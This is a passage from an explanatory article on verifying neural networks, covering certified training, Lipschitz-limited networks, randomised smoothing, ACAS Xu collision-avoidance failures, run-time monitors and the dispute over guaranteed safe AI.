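| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

Mixing helped a great deal at the smaller limit. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about six points but hardly changed certified accuracy.

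Some of this apparent progress came from better tuning of the newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues allowed each method 300 training configurations per benchmark and looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, the 2019 method CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in Mao and colleagues' tests. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 52.59% and 35.09%.

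Published figures are probably also too high because researchers commonly use the test images to choose their settings. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the search for settings with separate validation images. The results were worse for every method at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

Another recent approach trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma's method matches values inside the teacher, while *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* matches the teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. Both add interval bounds. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the first method reached 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy, and the second reached 79.21% and 65.08%.

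The second method uses a coefficient to weight the interval loss. When the researchers lowered this coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval loss had too little influence.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

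A developer can avoid a separate verifier by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, L, the steepest rate at which its scores can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee for ℓ2 changes:

safe radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4, no input change with an ℓ2 size below 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 can alter the answer. The factor √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time, so moving the list of scores by a distance d can shrink the gap between two of them by up to d√2.

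Calculating this radius takes one ordinary run of the network, but L has to be known and small. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper limit on L for the whole network. With 20 layers that each have a constant of 2, this limit is about a million, and a gap of 10 between the scores would guarantee a radius of only 0.000007.

Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, the gap between the top two class scores fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. In a network whose Lipschitz constant was limited to 1, the classification was proved not to change within a distance of about 0.24.

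The usual design therefore gives every layer a constant of at most 1. ReLU already meets this condition. A linear layer meets it if its weights never lengthen an input. A rotation is the simplest example because it preserves all lengths. Developers can add a penalty that pushes the weights towards such length-preserving matrices, but this may leave the constant slightly above 1. They can also calculate the weights with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is an unrestricted table of numbers and θᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. For a 2 × 2 table, the result is always a rotation. A third method changes the training step so that the weights never leave the permitted set.

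A small Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee a useful radius, because a network can have a tiny L just by giving every label almost the same score. The training loss must also reward a large gap between the correct label's score and the others. One common loss is zero when that gap is at least L√2 × ε and rises as the gap falls below that.

These networks used to be much smaller than ordinary ones. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion weights in *LipNeXt* and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type at an ℓ2 limit of 1. Standard transformers do not fit the approach because no fixed L limits their attention layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

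A program can also underestimate L, because a standard way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below and gives too small a number if stopped early. If the true constant is 1.25 and the program uses 1, every radius it reports is 25% too large. In a demonstration of its flaws, one published certifying program declared 98.42% of MNIST test digits robust at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58, although researchers found adversarial examples within that limit.

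### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns almost any classifier into one with a robustness guarantee, without examining its weights. The new, "smoothed" classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often when random noise is added to the image. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed the standard formula for the smoothed classifier's safe radius in 2019.

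To certify an image, a program works as follows, using the sample sizes from *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026):

1. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, runs the original network on each, and picks the most common label.
2. It makes 10,000 new copies and counts how often the network gives that label. New copies are necessary because the first 100 may have favoured the label by chance.
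3. From the count, it calculates a lower limit p on the label's true probability. The method for doing this has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a limit that is too high.
4. If p is above 50%, it certifies the ℓ2 radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it gives no certificate.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. The full formula is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels. The shorter version is always safe because p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, so it never gives a larger value than the full formula.

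The proof rests on a Lipschitz limit. Moving the image by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability by at most d/σ, whatever the original network is. Take σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and the label keeps a majority as long as this value stays above zero. The safe radius is therefore

0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

At a distance of 0.5, for example, the value is at least 1.326, so the label's probability is at least 90.8%. If the original classifier has a flat boundary, the probability falls exactly this fast when the image moves straight towards the boundary.

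An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 sounds large, but it has to cover the combined change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If every value changes by the same amount, that amount can be at most

1.16 / √3,072 ≈ 0.021,

or about 5/255. The certificate also covers a change of any single value from black to white, because that change has an ℓ2 size of only 1.

Guaranteeing robustness up to the usual limit of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) would have to be 3.48. Even if the network gives the same label to all 10,000 copies, the program can prove only that p is at least 99.93%, for which Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.2. Reaching 3.48 would require roughly 27,000 copies, all with the same label. More noise would increase the radius for the same p but would also make the image harder to recognise.

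The guarantee holds only with high probability because p is estimated from a sample. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, up to ten in 10,000 certificates would be wrong on average. Using more copies can reduce this chance but takes more computation.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network, run once on an image without noise, may still have an adversarial example very close to that image. To get the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the vote, running the network many times for every answer. Because the number of votes is limited, the result can occasionally differ from the label the certificate covers.

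The original network also has to recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 limit of 0.5. Their certified accuracy was 56% to 70% with noise in the training images, but 10% to 13%, close to guessing, with ordinary training.

The same paper replaces much of the sampling with a formula for how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification almost ten times as fast and much higher certified accuracy, for example 81.0% instead of 29.2% with uniform noise at an ℓ1 limit of 3. A guarantee for the approximation applies to the real network only if there is a proved limit on the error between them, so these figures can't be compared directly with certificates from ordinary smoothing.

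### What a guarantee costs on CIFAR-10

The networks Kaulen contributed to the 2026 verification competition show what certified training can now achieve. Ladner and colleagues report that a seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP reached 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255. At 8/255, a network with the same design reached 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy.

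The table compares the second of these with other networks at 8/255. SortNet is a specialised design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for ℓ∞ changes. The distilled network and its teacher come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which also lists SortNet's results.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP (2026 competition) | 57.19% | at most 36.83% | 35.49% |
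| Distilled network | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |

The MTL-IBP network mislabels 4,281 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, about ten times the 424 that the best adversarially trained network mislabels. But α,β-CROWN proved that 3,549 images have no adversarial example within the limit. It found adversarial examples for another 2,036 and ran out of time on the remaining 134. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%, so a better verifier could raise the proved share only slightly.

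The best adversarially trained network is probably more robust and more accurate than the certified network, but nobody has proved a useful minimum for its robustness. It also had a newer design and far more training images, among other advantages unrelated to the training objective. The distilled network and its teacher give a fairer comparison because they share a seven-layer design. Between these two, certified training lowered clean accuracy by 19.86 percentage points and accuracy under attack by 5.30 points.

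Distilled networks lose less accuracy on easier tasks. At a limit of 2/255, the distilled network's clean accuracy was 9.46 points lower than its teacher's. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, the difference was 0.58 points, and the distilled network was slightly more accurate than its teacher under AutoAttack. α,β-CROWN proved the MNIST network robust on 93.98% of the digits.

The proofs also take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to check the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours without changing the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

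### Is the cost inherent?

At 2/255, at least part of the loss in accuracy came from the training methods. Mao and colleagues' IBP network had 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, and the 2026 competition network improved on both figures by more than ten percentage points. The earlier network therefore had not reached the limit of what any network can do.

Progress at 8/255 has been much slower. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that it has stalled for IBP-based methods, since plain IBP is still among the best when well tuned. They suspect that these methods have also reached a performance barrier on MNIST at a limit of 0.3. SortNet, which uses a different design, reaches 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is higher than IBP-based methods have achieved, but still far below the best accuracy under attack.

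Training on more images helps to some extent. Brau and colleagues report that generated images have raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-limited networks by up to 8%, and that doubling the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, each further 5% takes twice as many images as the last.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not in itself rule out an accurate classifier. Researchers have proved that some kinds of network with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 as closely as desired. The result does not yet cover functions with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores each of ten labels. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them or that they would work on new photographs.

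People correctly classify an estimated 90% or so of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that much higher robust accuracy is possible at 8/255, although the attack targeted a network rather than people. A proof can only confirm robustness that a network already has, so any unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness would also limit certified networks. No one knows whether a network as accurate and robust as people would be easy enough to verify.

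## What separates a verified network from safe decisions?

A car could still hit someone even if a verifier has proved its network's answers stable around every image in a test set. Each proof covers a single answer near one labelled image, but a driving car keeps meeting new images and makes one decision after another. A proof of safe driving also needs a precise definition of safety and a model of how the car's surroundings respond to its actions.

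### The specification problem

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as needing three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Chip designers routinely have all three. For a network that recognises pedestrians, nobody has the property, which would have to state whether each possible grid of pixel values shows a person. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls writing this kind of specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Anyone who wrote one could use it to recognise pedestrians instead of the network.

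The collision-avoidance networks were easier to write specifications for because each of their inputs is a meaningful quantity, such as a distance or an angle. A few inequalities on these inputs can express "the other aircraft is directly ahead", but no short list of inequalities on pixel values can express "pedestrian".

Researchers who verify image classifiers prove local robustness around labelled photographs, which means that small changes to a photograph do not change the network's answer. This property is precise, but a stable answer can be wrong. Local robustness also treats all errors alike, whether the network misses a child on the road or a bird in a tree.

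Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. For example, a moving car should always keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement can be stated without referring to pixels or the network. *VERIFAI* follows the same approach and, like the falsifiers described earlier, analyses perception networks inside a simulated closed loop.

The next difficulty is modeling the environment. Seshia and colleagues say it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. If the model allows anything physically possible, another car can swerve into the road at any moment, and the verifier will report many crashes that no driver could avoid. A narrower model gives a more useful proof, but the proof holds only where the model's assumptions do. Seshia and colleagues want designers to extract these assumptions in a form that the car can check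 while driving, but report that this has worked only in simple cases. If the system keeps learning after its release, a proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

### Local proofs and new inputs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network is proved to classify the image, and every image within a set distance of it, correctly. If that distance is 8/255 in each pixel value, a new photograph will almost never fall within it of any test image. The neighbourhoods of ten thousand test images fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹ of the space of possible CIFAR-10 images, although real photographs also occupy only a small part of that space. If the test images are a fair sample of future ones, certified accuracy estimates how often a proof would succeed on new images, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular one.

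Some networks can produce a certificate for each new image. Lipschitz-limited networks do this in one run, while randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the image. But nobody has labelled the new image, so the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

An obvious remedy is to demand robustness everywhere. A classifier would be globally robust if

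for all inputs v and x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(v).

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that no classifier satisfies this for real-valued inputs unless it gives every input the same label. The label has to change somewhere along a straight line from an input labelled "cat" to one labelled "dog". Points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together, so for any ε above zero, some pair of them violates the formula.

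Their smallest example is a classifier with one input, trained on five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, while 0.7 and 1 have label 1. After training with standard software, the classifier switches from label 0 to label 1 at about 0.6946. It labels all five training numbers correctly and is locally robust at each of them for any ε below 0.0054. It is not robust at the switching point for any ε.

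Izza and Marques-Silva show that no collection of local robustness proofs can add up to a proof for every input. But they go too far in concluding that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" and that competition results declaring networks robust must be incorrect. A proof about one neighbourhood remains true whatever happens elsewhere, and a useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere. An image halfway between a cat and a dog, for example, may have no correct label.

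The theorem assumes that robustness must hold at every point in the input space. If it had to hold only for realistic photographs, and none of them lay near a decision boundary, a classifier could be globally robust. But verifying this would require a formula for "realistic photograph", which is no easier to write than one for "pedestrian".

One definition of robustness, from Katz and colleagues, allows the network's scores to change by a small amount δ between nearby inputs, but a small change in score can still change the label. Another requires robustness only around a fixed, finite set of inputs, but Izza and Marques-Silva point out that nobody would need a learned model if all its inputs were known in advance.

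A more promising option is to let the classifier abstain. In the one-number example with ε = 0.1, if it abstained within 0.05 of the boundary, no two inputs within 0.1 of each other would get opposite labels. But it would no longer answer for the training example 0.7, which it used to get right. In a car or an aircraft, something other than the classifier would then have to decide what to do.

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, check a whole range of inputs by comparing networks. They train several networks for the same task and find the largest difference between each pair's outputs anywhere in the range. They do this by binary search, using a verifier to check at each step whether the outputs can differ by a given amount. They then discard the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the rest, and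 repeat.

Using a verifier to measure agreement between networks ranked them by how well they handled unfamiliar inputs, and did so better than gradient searches for disagreements. The tests included an internet congestion controller trained only on synthetic data. The verifier's results cover every input in the range, but they only show how far the networks agree. It is a hypothesis that networks that agree are right, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

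### Attackers who ignore the limit

A perfect proof within ε would also say nothing about larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to keep their changes small. They distinguished attackers who

- must make changes that nobody can notice,
- may change an input freely as long as its content survives,
- may use any input that looks unsuspicious,
- must deliver some payload, such as an advertisement or working malware, or
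- may use any input at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes real cases for four of its five kinds of attacker, but no convincing case of the fifth, an attacker who must limit changes to ones people can't notice. Spammers design images from scratch, and a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone does not care whether the attack looks odd.

The usual example in the literature is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, and shops sell T-shirts with road signs on them, so a car has to cope with missing and misplaced signs even when no one attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier would be better if it made fewer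 errors under imperceptible attacks but more on ordinary signs.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits are also poor measures of what people notice. Hardly anyone would notice if an image of a black shape on white moved sideways by one pixel, but some values along the edge would change from 0 to 1, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

Robustness to small changes is still useful. Most attackers who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails within ε is vulnerable to them too. A proof of robustness within ε rules out attacks that use these small changes, but not attacks that use larger ones.

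### Following the loop

Closed-loop verification covers a series of decisions and their effects. Take a simplified car that approaches an obstacle. Once a second, a network reads the distance and chooses the speed for the next second. Suppose that the chosen speed, in metres per second, always happens to be half the distance in metres. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a set of possible states, such as every distance from 40 to 60 metres.
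2. It calculates bounds on the network's output over that set. Here the speed lies between 20 and 30 metres per second.
3. It applies the dynamics, the rules for how the state changes. The new distance is the old distance minus the distance travelled.
4. It checks whether the new set contains a collision. If not, the new set becomes the starting set for the next second.

If the verifier treats distance and speed as independent, it calculates that the car is between 40 − 30 = 10 and 60 − 20 = 40 metres away after one second, and between −10 and 35 metres away after two. The second range includes a collision, which is a false alarm because the real car halves its distance every second. It is 20 to 30 metres away after one second and 10 to 15 after two, and it never reaches the obstacle.

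The same error makes interval bounds loose inside a network, but here it also grows with every decision. A verifier can reduce it by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces or by tracking how speed depends on distance. Both take more computation, which adds up over the many steps of a long journey.

### Collision avoidance in flight

ACAS Xu is a good test of whether network-level proofs are enough, because Katz and colleagues had already proved many properties of its prototype networks. For example, they proved that the system commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the aircraft do not collide.

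They made the task easy for the system. The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. A weak turn changes its heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees. The system fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same height.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. Each network then receives only a limited number of combinations of values, so the verifier can run it on every one instead of calculating bounds. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs.

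They also worked backwards from collisions. Their program divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to position, heading, both speeds, the previous advice and whether the aircraft are changing height relative to each other. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each piece of advice, then runs the networks on those states and keeps only the ones in which they would have given that advice. Then it goes back another second. If no states remain, the collisions in that group cannot happen. If the path leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a route from a normal start to a collision. It replays that route with the original networks, without rounding, and uses a finer grid if the aircraft no longer collide.

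The program usually found a real failure within a minute. In one case, the aircraft using the system was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into that path. That behaviour is compatible with the proved requirement to turn when an aircraft is ahead.

In another case, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but the opposite end of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Local robustness would not have prevented it, because the two inputs are far apart in every norm.

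Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same height, and another 100 between aircraft changing height relative to each other. The same-height batches averaged 17 failures each. The changing-height batches averaged 0.07, or about one failure in 21 million encounters. In all the simulated changing-height failures, the system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

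Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies to the system with rounding, not the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

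These results also matter for certification, because evaluators often compare the average number of near-collisions in many simulations with and without an avoidance system, and that average can hide collisions the system itself causes. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could make certification easier, because a rounded network behaves like a large lookup table that an evaluator can check entry by entry. However, rounding usually makes control slightly worse.

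### Handing over to a simpler controller

A developer can also leave the network unverified and watch it during use. A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the safety proof assumed, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two differ. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called black-box simplex, in which the monitor only has to ensure that the backup controller can still rescue the system, so the developer does not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

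Suppose the backup brakes a car at 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. An obstacle is 65 metres ahead, and the network's command is to keep driving at the same speed. After one more second the car would be 45 metres from the obstacle and could still stop in time, but after two seconds it would be only 25 metres away. The monitor therefore allows one more second and then hands control to the backup, which stops the car 5 metres short of the obstacle. The argument does not depend on the network's size or training.

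The monitor depends on the measured distance. If that measurement comes from the same camera network that failed to detect the obstacle, the monitor will not intervene. A separate sensor such as radar helps, provided that it does not fail in the same situations. The system also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, which is usually possible for a car but not for an aircraft in flight.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

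Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of engineering to much more capable AI systems, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue mainly that tests cannot cover every input and future situation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that society already demands strong evidence of safety for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and that developers of powerful AI should have to provide it too.

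The critic Andrew Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him as writing that the guarantees will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of reality. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that its software was free of certain design errors but had no proof that it would land safely or that a transistor would not fail.

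The response is that, although every guarantee is relative to a model, the model need not be exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, which includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. A model may leave a temperature unknown and still correctly guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of exceeding a limit is at most 1%. Agustin Martinez Suñe makes the same point in a reply to Dickson, who had described the approach as promising a failure rate of zero.

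ACAS Xu shows how hard it is to make a model both sound and useful. Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flies straight, which real pilots do not always do. A sound model would have to include every manoeuvre the other aircraft could make, but then no system would pass, because a faster aircraft whose pilot wants a collision can cause one whatever the system does. Assigning probabilities to the manoeuvres avoids this problem, but the guarantee then depends on those probabilities being right.

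Biology is a harder case. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce something harmful, since that seems to require simulating a human body. The response proposes checking instead whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, since a virus with no such protein cannot infect people. This check needs much less computation, but according to the response it is still beyond current capabilities, and a rule based on it would also block some useful gene therapies.

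Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The response suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but someone would have to make those trustworthy too.

Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to find. The response cites AI theorem provers whose success rate on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and such systems have improved greatly since then. Dickson replies that the harder work comes earlier, in building the model and the specification. The ACAS Xu failures support him on this point, because the network-level proofs were correct but the requirements were too weak.

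Other critics are more moderate. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favours a mix of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible". Another commenter asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, which seems necessary to prove that an AI system will not manipulate people.

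The response does not offer such a model. It describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on individual people's behavior, and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It also argues that verified software alone would be valuable because it would leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit. Dickson also expects proofs about software to remain useful, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much of the physical world a sound model can cover.
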